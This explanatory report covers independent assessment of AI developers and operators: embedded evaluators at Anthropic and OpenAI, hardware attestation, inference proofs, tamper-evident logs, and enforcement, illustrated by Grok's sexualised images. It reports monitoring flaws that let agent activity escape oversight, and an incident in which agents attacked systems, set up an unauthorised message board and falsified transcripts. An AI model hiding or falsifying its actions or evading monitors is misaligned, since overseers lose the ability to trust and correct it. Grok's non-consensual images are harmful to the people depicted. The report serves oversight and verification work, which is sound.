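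The evaluator worked on live monitoring systems and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. Some agent activity escaped the monitors, and the monitors could miss harmful behaviour in the activity they covered. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A document review would probably have missed it, because Anthropic couldn't have documented a flaw it didn't know about.

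The assessment was narrow. METR's public account doesn't mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether the alarm reaches a person in time. The assessment was also a one-off, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings, but METR's account describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused. METR found several flaws in three weeks, but that number is weak evidence of how many remained.

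### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026

The second case was an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI for six days instead of the two they had planned. OpenAI invited them back twice, after they asked how it compiled the data and pointed out gaps in what they had received.

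The return visits greatly improved the evidence. On the first two visits the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and by the third they had about 1,300. They also had 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits for its analysis.

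The investigators couldn't question the model behind most of the attack or run experiments on it, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not retrieve it themselves. The agreed scope excluded a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The report can therefore help readers understand why the agents behaved as they did, but not judge whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate.

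The investigators tested how complete their data was by picking 100 board messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that those transcripts had gaps, so they could see a little over 90% of the activity. Other inspectors could use the same check, because it compares two kinds of record instead of relying on the operator's assurance that it has supplied everything.

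The agents, not OpenAI, had falsified some of the records, disguising actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out more successful tampering. An honest operator may therefore give an inspector false evidence. In October, METR argued that developers should protect their tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

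The investigators also had more evidence than they could read themselves. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had less than seven minutes per transcript, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the attackers, and METR was not confident that it would have noticed if the agents had lied. The completeness check doesn't remove this weakness, because it measures how much evidence the investigators held, not how well the agents read it.

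### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed since October

Both companies' chief executives promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, but the resulting agreements differ considerably. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

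Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators. The lowest tier carries out narrow investigations, the middle tier receives more information, and the highest has employee-like access. Publication rights also vary by tier. METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier in October. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the lowest and was reviewing one chapter of a risk report. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic had named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. However, Reuters describes every partnership except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access.

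At OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the system that monitors internal agents for misaligned behaviour. METR announced on 22 October that they too had found several new vulnerabilities. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is to place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

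1. Training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developer's intentions.
2. Demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models and saved training versions, relevant training data, monitoring systems and researchers. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that this access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The difference matters most for unexpected problems, because an evaluator who receives materials selected for an agreed question can answer that question well but may never see records that would reveal a different problem.

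Anthropic and OpenAI also treat conversations with staff differently. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections, but it also makes interviews much less useful where they are needed most, when an employee knows something that nobody wrote down.

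Employees may be wary of talking. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Interviews will yield less if employees believe the two were dismissed for that reason, whether or not they were.

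### Operators' objections and the available replies

The strongest objections concern trade secrets. An evaluator working inside a company learns things that aren't in its documents, such as how engineers approach problems, and may overhear unrelated conversations. Other industries limit what inspectors can see and take away. In US patent cases, experts may read an opponent's source code only on secured computers at the offices of the opponent's lawyers, where they can't remove copies and every inspection is logged. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI companies, along with vetting, supervision, seating away from unrelated work and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator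 could pose less risk than an employee who is free to leave for a rival.

These measures don't help when the secret itself is evidence about the risk. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, on intellectual-property grounds. A reader trying to understand why the agents behaved as they did would look for those details. Redaction rules can reduce this problem. Charnock and colleagues propose letting companies remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and requiring evaluators to state whether a redaction matters to the conclusions. The reader still has to rely on the evaluator's judgement of what is missing.

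Security is a reason to prefer on-site evaluation. Remote evaluation usually means sending access credentials over the internet, and an attacker who obtained them might be able to steal weights or tamper with safeguards. On site, evaluators can use the company's own devices, but they can still be targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, the strictest of which restricts information to a closed group even within METR.

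A company may also fear that the findings will be used against it in court. After a data breach at the US bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. An agreement can require evaluators to warn the company of such a demand and to seek confidential treatment, but it can't cancel a court order. While assessments remain voluntary, only the companies that accept them create this evidence against themselves. Contract terms can't fix this imbalance, but requiring every large developer to accept an assessment would. Evaluators need protection too, so Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies promise in advance not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

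The last objection is that companies must spend staff time vetting evaluators, setting up their access and answering their questions. Standard contracts and a dedicated liaison reduce this work, and a continuous arrangement avoids repeating it for each visit. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the burden, but this is a forecast because so few assessments have been completed. The burden may be heavier for evaluators, because few organisations can do the work and any staff they place inside a developer are unavailable for other tests.

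Some safeguards also make inspections less effective. If a company logs everything an evaluator opens, it can see what the evaluator is investigating, and an escort at an interview may discourage the employee from speaking freely. The agreement could let evaluators speak to staff privately and allow only a security team to read the logs. It could also require the company to give reasons whenever it refuses access, as Charnock and colleagues recommend.

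### From a few large developers to thousands of operators

Embedded assessment suits organisations that are few, large and able to provide an office. Similarly, the US regulator of national banks keeps a continuous on-site presence only at those with more than $500 billion in assets. Assessing each of the roughly 23,000 exposed servers that SentinelLABS saw repeatedly would take about 1,500 person-years if one evaluator spent three weeks on each.

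A small host also has less to inspect. In the twelve-host example, the assistant's weights and architecture are already public, so an inspection wouldn't expose the most sensitive trade secrets. The inspector mainly needs the configuration history, the system prompts, the incident tickets and a sample of logs with customers' personal data removed. A host could provide most of this remotely in a standard format. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR used a common questionnaire at four large developers and obtained information that their public documents didn't contain. Written answers are easy to collect, but the inspector again has to trust what the operator says.

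Random inspections would make false answers riskier. Suppose inspectors examined 300 operators chosen at random from 20,000, spending two days on each. This would take one person 600 working days, or somewhat under three years. If the checks were reliable and found no violations, the share of violators among all 20,000 would probably be below 1%, by the same arithmetic as for 300 refusals. But 98.5% of the operators would not have been inspected, and any one of them could still be a violator.

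Inspectors could also start with the operators that public tests have flagged. In the earlier example of 1,000 endpoints, 67 failed a test for model substitution, but only 18 had broken the rule. Reading the configuration histories of all 67 would take 134 days at the same pace. It could clear most of the 49 compliant hosts, including those with an unusual but permitted system prompt, which a retest through the public interface often can't do.

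Inspectors can examine an operator's records, systems and staff only if the operator lets them in. A marketplace could make inspection a condition of listing, and a developer could write it into the licence for its weights. Neither condition would reach someone who runs a model at home and sells no access to it, and an operator that expects to fail an inspection can leave the marketplace. Shared suppliers may extend inspectors' reach somewhat. If hundreds of operators use the same cloud service or serving software, one inspection can check what they share, but each operator still chooses its own settings.

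## Technical evidence that does not depend on the operator's word

Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level requires an auditor to rule out serious deception, which takes evidence that the operator could not have altered. Three technical methods supply some of this evidence without requiring the operator to publish its model or its users' conversations.

All three use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data of any size. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same hash. An operator can therefore publish the hash of a secret file now, which cryptographers call a commitment, and reveal the file later. Anyone who kept the hash can then check that the file is the same.

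| Method | What goes in | What the monitor receives | Whom or what it must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The software and model that a protected machine loads | A signed hash of what the machine loaded | The chip makers, the holders of the signing keys, and whoever approved the software |
| Checked inference | Values that the host saves while the model writes an answer | A small record with each answer, and a recomputation or proof for a sample | The proof system or its own copy of the model, and its ability to sample without warning |
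| Tamper-evident log | A hash of each record, added when the host creates it | A regular hash of the whole log, and short proofs about single entries | Whoever decides what to record |

### A hash signed by the hardware

Hardware attestation uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how this works on a server with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. For rule 1 in the twelve-host example, which requires each host to serve the named model, a check could go as follows:

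1. The monitor hashes the developer's published weights, the permitted serving software and the permitted settings, and lists the results it will accept.
2. The host starts the software inside the protected environment, and the hardware computes a hash of what it loads.
3. The processor signs this hash with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. The graphics chip adds a signed report of its own.
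4. The monitor's or customer's software checks the signatures and compares the hash with the list before it sends a request.

The measurement has to cover the weights and the system prompt as well as the program. Otherwise the host could start the right program, pass the check and then load a cheaper model. With all three covered, the monitor gets an exact match or mismatch, whereas a test on the returned text gives only a probability.

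The result applies only to the machine the monitor reached. A host could run ten protected machines and five ordinary ones, and serve one client from the ordinary ones. That client is safe only if its own software runs the same check on every connection.

Apple has built this check into its devices for Private Cloud Compute, its service for requests that need larger models than a phone can run. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to machines that attest to running publicly listed software, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces the release of the source code that creates and checks these attestations. The browser company Brave has tried a similar check for its assistant, using a DeepSeek model that NEAR AI hosts, according to Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency*. CyberInsider reports that in the first phase Brave checked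 the attestations itself and showed users a label, so users still had to trust Brave. NEAR AI sells attested inference and lists the Government of Bermuda among its customers.

How much confidential computing slows a model depends heavily on the chips and the software. On Nvidia's B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1.5% with four chips and 3% with eight, but the loss was 30% to 40% with unpatched software or unfavourable workloads. They work for a confidential-computing company, though they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports results for an older chip. With protection on, output fell by 15% for one model, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and by 17% for another, from 994 to 820. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because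 it divides the loss by the protected speed.) Neither study tested whether the protection withstands an attack.

Security depends on several parties besides the host. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warned that attestation gives Apple's users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the signing keys. According to a critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, Apple has since moved its most capable model to Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, which makes security depend on more companies. The post also objects that outsiders can't rebuild the software from its published source and confirm that it matches what the machines run.

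The hardware can have flaws, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 generation left some parts of the system unencrypted. Rule 1 is also a hard case for this technology because the suspect is the host, which may keep the machine in its own building.

Attestation does little to help verify compliance with rule 3, which requires hosts to report serious incidents within 15 days. It could show that a host's ticketing software ran unmodified and stamped each ticket with the right time, but not whether an employee had heard about the incident a week before opening the ticket.

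### Random audits of committed answers

A host without protected graphics chips can commit to every answer as it produces it, then prove a few of them when a monitor asks. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed such a scheme for services whose models are secret:

1. The host publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model.
2. Whenever the model has to choose a token, the host saves the scores that determined the choice. It sends the customer a hash of these scores along with the answer.
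3. The monitor sends requests as an ordinary customer. Only after it has received the answer and the hash does it reveal that the request was an audit.
4. The host runs the request through the full-precision model, forcing it to make the same choices as before. It then proves that the saved scores match the hash and produce the answer, and how far they are from the full-precision scores.
5. The monitor flags the answer if too many of these distances exceed a threshold.

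Step 4 forces the same token choices because tiny rounding differences can change one token, after which two honest runs may produce entirely different texts. The distance at each token is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one set of predictions into the other. When LLaMA3-70B ran normally, this distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens. The share was 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic and 11% when the much smaller LLaMA3-8B replaced the original model.

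Auditing a single answer often fails to detect a substitution. Depending on the model and the type of question, the test flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of answers that used 8-bit arithmetic, and 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model. Guo and colleagues therefore propose auditing about 3,000 requests a day and rejecting a host after four or more flags. If a host used 8-bit arithmetic for a tenth of its traffic, then at the lowest detection rate the monitor would see an average of 3.9 flags a day, and at least four on about 55% of days. The host would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding rejection for a week. If the host instead sent that tenth to a much smaller model, even at the lowest detection rate 200 audits would produce at least four flags about 97% of the time.

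Guo and colleagues estimate a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 answers. None of the honest answers they tested exceeded the threshold, so they extrapolated this rate from a statistical model fitted to the most extreme ones. Zero false alarms in 3,000 answers would by itself be compatible with any rate up to about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were that high, the monitor would wrongly reject an honest host on about 35% of days.

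Saving and committing to the scores reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. At 400 times, 3,000 audits would take as much running time as 1.2 million ordinary answers, which is about 0.1% of the daily workload of a service that handles a billion requests a day, but twelve times that of a host that handles 100,000. Small hosts would need fewer audits, so their monitors would have to accept slower detection.

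Guo and colleagues present the scheme as independent of trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs inside a protected Intel processor. A monitor using the prototype would still have to trust Intel. A purely mathematical proof could replace the processor but would require much more computation.

The scheme also assumes that the host cheats to save money, does so on at least a tenth of requests, and can't recognise the monitor. The last assumption matters less if customers can ask for proofs too. Every customer receives a hash with each answer, so a large client that suspects the host is cheating it alone could demand proofs for its own requests, provided the host still has the saved scores.

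When a model is secret, the published hash still prevents the host from changing models unnoticed, but an outsider can't tell whether the hashed model is the advertised one. The twelve hosts serve an open-weight model, so anyone can compute the correct hash.

For rule 3, if hosts also signed the hashes, a user who received a harmful answer could show which host sent it. The signature would help show that an incident happened, but not when the host's staff learned of it.

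### Recomputing or proving a whole answer

When the weights are public, the monitor can rerun the request on its own copy. It can't require identical results, because machines round numbers differently even when the host is honest. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens, since rounding disturbs large values least. Each record takes 258 bytes. The monitor then feeds the finished answer through its copy in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the resulting values with the host's.

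In the experiments, this method made no errors in telling four models apart, detecting three added system prompts, or detecting 16-bit calculation where the monitor expected 32-bit. Distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit calculation was harder, and Ong and colleagues expect small prompt changes to be hard to detect too. A host can also defeat the check by generating the answer with a model that needs less compute, then running the claimed model over the text once to produce a valid record.

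*DiFR* prevents this by having the monitor choose the seed, a number that determines every random choice during generation. The monitor can then run its own copy of the model to predict nearly every token the host should return. When hosts ran the model honestly, more than 98% of tokens matched. The test detected 4-bit weights within about 300 tokens, but needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits.

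The host needs to return only text, but it must also accept the customer's seed and choose tokens by a known procedure. If the customer sets the temperature to zero, the model always picks the most likely token and needs no seed, so a monitor can already spot-check hosts with such requests. However, a dishonest host could use the genuine model for those requests and a different one for the rest.

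To check rule 1, a monitor that reruns requests also needs everything the host placed before the user's text. A host with a permitted but secret system prompt would have to show it to the monitor.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that the host ran a particular calculation correctly, without revealing secret inputs such as the weights. The monitor doesn't have to trust a chip maker or repeat the work. The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, takes about 15 minutes for a model of up to 13 billion parameters.

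Proofs of model computations now require fewer resources. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about training, reports 130.6 seconds to prove a 512-token run of a 13-billion-parameter model, counting only the operations the proof covers. The smallest model tested, about a hundredth of the size, took 15.7 seconds. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so many machines can work at once. Its proofs take about 7 kilobytes per layer, but the largest layers measured were less than a fifth as wide as those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

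Anchuri and colleagues' method is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. The host commits to every intermediate value in the calculation. The monitor picks a random value in the output, checks it against the values and weights that should have produced it, then repeats the check on one of those values, and so on back to the input. This reduces the host's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. The method can detect a model that behaves very differently from the claimed one, but it reveals some of the model's internal values and doesn't prove that every step was correct.

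IMMACULATE, TOPLOC and DiFR all have public code, but they are research prototypes. Except for checks at temperature zero, a monitor can use them only if the host changes its service.

### Logs that reveal later changes

A tamper-evident log protects records unrelated to running a model, such as incident tickets. It usually arranges hashes in a tree. In a log with eight entries, the host hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, leaving four hashes, then two, then one. This last hash, the root, depends on every entry, and the host gives it to the monitor.

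To prove later that entry 3 belongs to the log, the host supplies the entry and three hashes:

1. The monitor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
2. It combines that result with the hash that covers entries 1 and 2.
3. It combines the new result with the hash that covers entries 5 to 8, and compares the outcome with the root it already holds.

If the host has changed entry 3, the result won't match. Each extra level doubles the number of entries and adds one hash to the proof. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a monitor needs only 20 hashes to check that an entry belongs to a log of a million. With standard 32-byte hashes, the proof is 640 bytes, and the monitor doesn't have to see the other entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

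Certificate Transparency has used this design on the web for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that a particular key belongs to the bank's website. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and a mistaken or compromised one can certify an impostor's key. In 2011, an intruder used the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue false certificates for Google and other sites.

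Under Certificate Transparency, an authority submits each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it. Chrome has required such promises for new certificates since 2018. Website owners, or companies working for them, watch the logs for certificates they never requested. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the certificate is hard to use without leaving public evidence.

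A log operator could still cheat by showing one version of the log to browsers and another to the people watching it. Each version would be consistent on its own, so outsiders have to compare the roots they received. A monitor of the twelve hosts should therefore publish the roots it receives or share them with other monitors.

Apple applies the same idea to AI by recording software releases for Private Cloud Compute in an append-only log, according to the announcement that Willison quotes. A rule 1 log could hold a hash of every change to a host's weights, prompts and settings. A host that logged a cheaper model in April could not rewrite the entry before an inspection in June. But it could log the right model while running the cheaper one, so the log should also include the signed hardware reports.

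For rule 3, suppose a support worker opens a ticket about a serious incident on 3 March. The host adds the ticket's hash to its log, and the monitor receives the new root that evening. The report arrives on 25 March, a week late. The host can't change the date on the ticket to 12 March, because the altered ticket would no longer match its hash. It also can't show a newer ticket instead, because the monitor can ask it to reveal the record behind every entry from that month.

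### Harmful answers and missing entries

A host can follow rule 1 while breaking rule 2. If the assistant helps with a forbidden request, a genuine hardware report and a correct proof of the computation show where the answer came from, but not whether it was harmful.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues describe a prototype that runs safety tests inside a trusted execution environment. The weights can stay hidden from the auditor, and the test questions from the developer. Users can check that they are talking to the model that passed. The prototype could help with rule 2 and with promises to carry out safety tests, though the result covers only the questions in the test.

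Logs can't reveal events that nobody recorded. If employees discuss an incident by phone and open a ticket twelve days later, the log will show the correct date for the ticket but no trace of the earlier discussion. Certificate Transparency reduces this problem because browsers reject certificates that lack proof of submission to a log, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to submit them. A customer's software could likewise reject answers that arrive without a commitment, but this kind of check doesn't work for incidents, because nobody is in a position to reject an unlogged one.

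The monitor can enforce part of rule 3 by measuring the deadline from when an outsider complains. Each host could be required to return a signed receipt for every complaint and log the complaint within a day. A user whose receipt had no matching log entry after a day would then have proof of a violation. To check whether a host issues receipts, the monitor could ask 20 users with genuine complaints to submit them and report whether they get one. A host that ignored one complaint in five at random would have only about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of handling all 20 correctly. The test would not cover incidents that the host's own staff discover, so the monitor would still need interviews and other internal records for those.

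## From a finding to a correction or a penalty

A monitor with evidence of a violation has to decide whom to tell, how sure to be before telling them, and what to do if the operator ignores the report. Suppose a text test flags one of the twelve hosts for serving a cheaper model. In the earlier example of 1,000 endpoints, only about 27% of those flagged once had broken the rule. A single flag is therefore much too weak for a public accusation, but it may justify a private question, because an innocent host loses little by answering one.

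### How sure to be before each step

How much proof a monitor needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let P be the probability that the host has broken the rule, and suppose acting against an innocent host does c times as much harm as failing to act against a guilty one. Acting is then better on average if (1 − P)c < P, which means P > c/(1 + c).

If a needless private question does a quarter as much harm as ignoring a real violation, the monitor should ask whenever P is above 20%. If publicly naming an innocent host is nine times as bad as failing to name a guilty one, the monitor should name a host only when P is above 90%. In the same example, a second, independent test gave 87%, which would fall just short. Nobody can measure c precisely, but a monitor that fixes its thresholds before testing can't lower them later for a host it dislikes.

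A full sequence could go as follows:

1. Confirm the finding with fresh requests and, if possible, a different kind of test.
2. Save the exact requests, full answers, times, settings and test code, and give a hash of the file to someone independent. The monitor can then show later that it hasn't edited the file.
3. Tell the host privately which rule it seems to have broken, with enough examples for its engineers to reproduce the fault. Keep the other test questions secret, so that the host can't fix only the answers it has seen.
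4. Invite a reply, and check any explanation that could clear the host, such as a permitted system prompt.
5. Set a deadline that suits the harm. A host might get a month to replace a low-precision copy, but only hours to stop an agent that is breaking into other systems.
6. Retest with new questions, from accounts the host doesn't know, against a pass mark fixed in advance.
7. Publish the result, or pass the evidence to someone with power over the host.

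In an emergency, the monitor may have to publish a warning before the host replies, if users are in danger and the warning could help them protect themselves.

Regulators follow a similar sequence, but the law sets their thresholds. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that the British communications regulator needs reasonable grounds to believe that a company has failed in its duties before issuing a provisional notice. The company can then respond in full before Ofcom makes its final decision.

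A right of reply is most useful when the monitor might have blamed the wrong organisation. Perplexity, for example, replied to Cloudflare that some of the disguised traffic came from another company's browsers. A monitor should check a claim like this before it publishes.

Some accusations will still be wrong. When one is, the monitor should publish a correction where it published the accusation, rather than just quietly deleting it, and send the correction to every marketplace or customer it had alerted. Someone who didn't run the original test should decide disputed cases. The monitor also has to find the cause of the error, because the same cause, such as an unlisted system prompt, may have led it to flag other innocent hosts.

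### Counting Grok's images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users of Musk's social network X mention @Grok in a post. In December 2025, users increasingly replied to other people's photographs by asking @Grok to undress the person shown. The account often complied and posted the altered picture publicly, so outsiders could count violations without sending Grok any requests themselves.

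Bouchaud (2026) made an early count for the European nonprofit AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*. On 2 January he collected, without filtering for content, 20,000 images that @Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January. One of Google's Gemini models classified each image by the apparent age and gender of anyone shown and by whether they wore minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. About 53% of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

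Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar shares. A check of that size can confirm a share of about half only to within roughly 10 percentage points. The count also measured clothing rather than consent, which matters more to the victims. A separate collection of 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok gives some indirect evidence about consent. Over 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post.

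The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January, according to a New York Times article in a document of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that seemed to show children. It scaled these numbers up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. This produced estimates of about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

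The estimate for children is much less certain because it multiplies a small count by about 230. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before any mistakes in judging age or sexual content. Bouchaud's sample is another reason for caution. About 2% of his images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but when he examined these by hand, he found 30 young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of his sample, compared with 0.5% in CCDH's. The dates and definitions differ, so both figures could be right.

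People tend to drop such limits when they repeat a number. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's figure was a central estimate, not a minimum, and it counted sexualised images of apparent children, which does not establish that each image legally qualifies as such material. CCDH's estimate, stated accurately, would have been enough to justify an urgent investigation.

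### What X changed and what it left in place

The dates below come mainly from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), Ofcom, and the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation |
| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its count; Ofcom contacts X and demands an explanation by 9 January |
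| 8 January | The European Commission extends an order that X preserve its Grok documents, until the end of 2026 |
| 9 January | X replies to Ofcom and limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 15 January | X announces measures to stop @Grok from creating intimate images of people |
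| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 17 February | Ofcom announces a test of X and Grok with its own accounts and devices |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation, which remains open |

X made its main changes within ten days of Ofcom's first contact. CCDH's estimate can't have prompted them, because it came out a week later, on 22 January. AI Forensics' count could have prompted them, but so could the press coverage, Ofcom's deadline or the two national blocks, and there is no way to separate their effects.

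AI Forensics then retested and found that by 13–14 January, the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. It takes this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. But the fall came before X's 15 January announcement and after X had changed who could request images. Verified users made 22% of the images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards, so part of the drop could reflect a different group of users. A monitor could test this by sending the same requests from a paying account before and after a change.

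The correction was incomplete in other ways. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January. The standalone Grok website and app also remained available, and AI Forensics found their output more explicit than what @Grok had posted on X. As of 20 January, Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* notes that Reuters later found Grok still produced such images even when testers said the person had not consented. A retest that covered only @Grok would have shown a large improvement and missed these problems.

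### The regulators' cases

Ofcom acted quickly but had power over only part of the problem. The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in its February update that it therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, only whether that service needed age checks for pornography. The duties that applied to the company's model thus depended on where a user typed the request.

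Ofcom used legal powers to demand information from X. During the investigation, it found that some age-gated pornography was visible to accounts that had not proved their age. This fault had little to do with Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. In October, nine months into the investigation, Ofcom set aside the child-protection duties without a finding to concentrate on illegal content. It had not issued a provisional notice at that point. By then, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had also stopped UK users of standalone Grok from generating or viewing pornography, although Ofcom had never opened a formal case against the company.

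The Commission's case concerns X's duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X may also have had to submit a special risk report before it added Grok's functions. The Commission saw no need for immediate measures in January because, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, X kept adjusting its filters.

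Vergnolle, writing in December, treated the case as still undecided. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". AI Forensics adds that X did name generative AI in general as a significant source of risk. These documents may matter more to the outcome than the image counts, because the Commission can establish from X's own files whether X assessed the risk in advance, regardless of whether the true number of images was 19,000 or 28,000.

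### Who can put pressure on an operator

A monitor usually has no power over an operator except publicity, so it needs to know who else has power over the operator. The table covers operators in general, including the twelve hosts.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Cancel, demand refunds, write tests into contracts | A small customer has little influence |
| Gateways that route requests to hosts | Rank an endpoint lower, suspend it or delist it | The host can still sell directly |
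| Infrastructure companies | Block an agent's traffic or switch off a rented machine | Blocking may hit innocent customers who share an address |
| Developers | End a host's licence to use the weights or the model's name | They may have to sue, and can't recall the weights |
| Certifiers | Suspend or withdraw a certificate | It matters only if buyers ask for one |
| Insurers | Raise the premium or refuse cover | They may wait until the policy is due for renewal |
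| Courts | Award damages or order changes | Cases are slow, and someone has to bring one |
| Regulators | Demand records, order changes, impose fines | They can act only within their statute |

A gateway is probably the best place to start with the host that swapped its model, because it can test the endpoint itself, act under its own contract, and restore the listing once the host passes a retest. A regulator might have no rule that covers the substitution. If an agent breaks into other people's systems, an infrastructure company can act within minutes, whereas withdrawing a certificate three months later would be too late to protect anyone.

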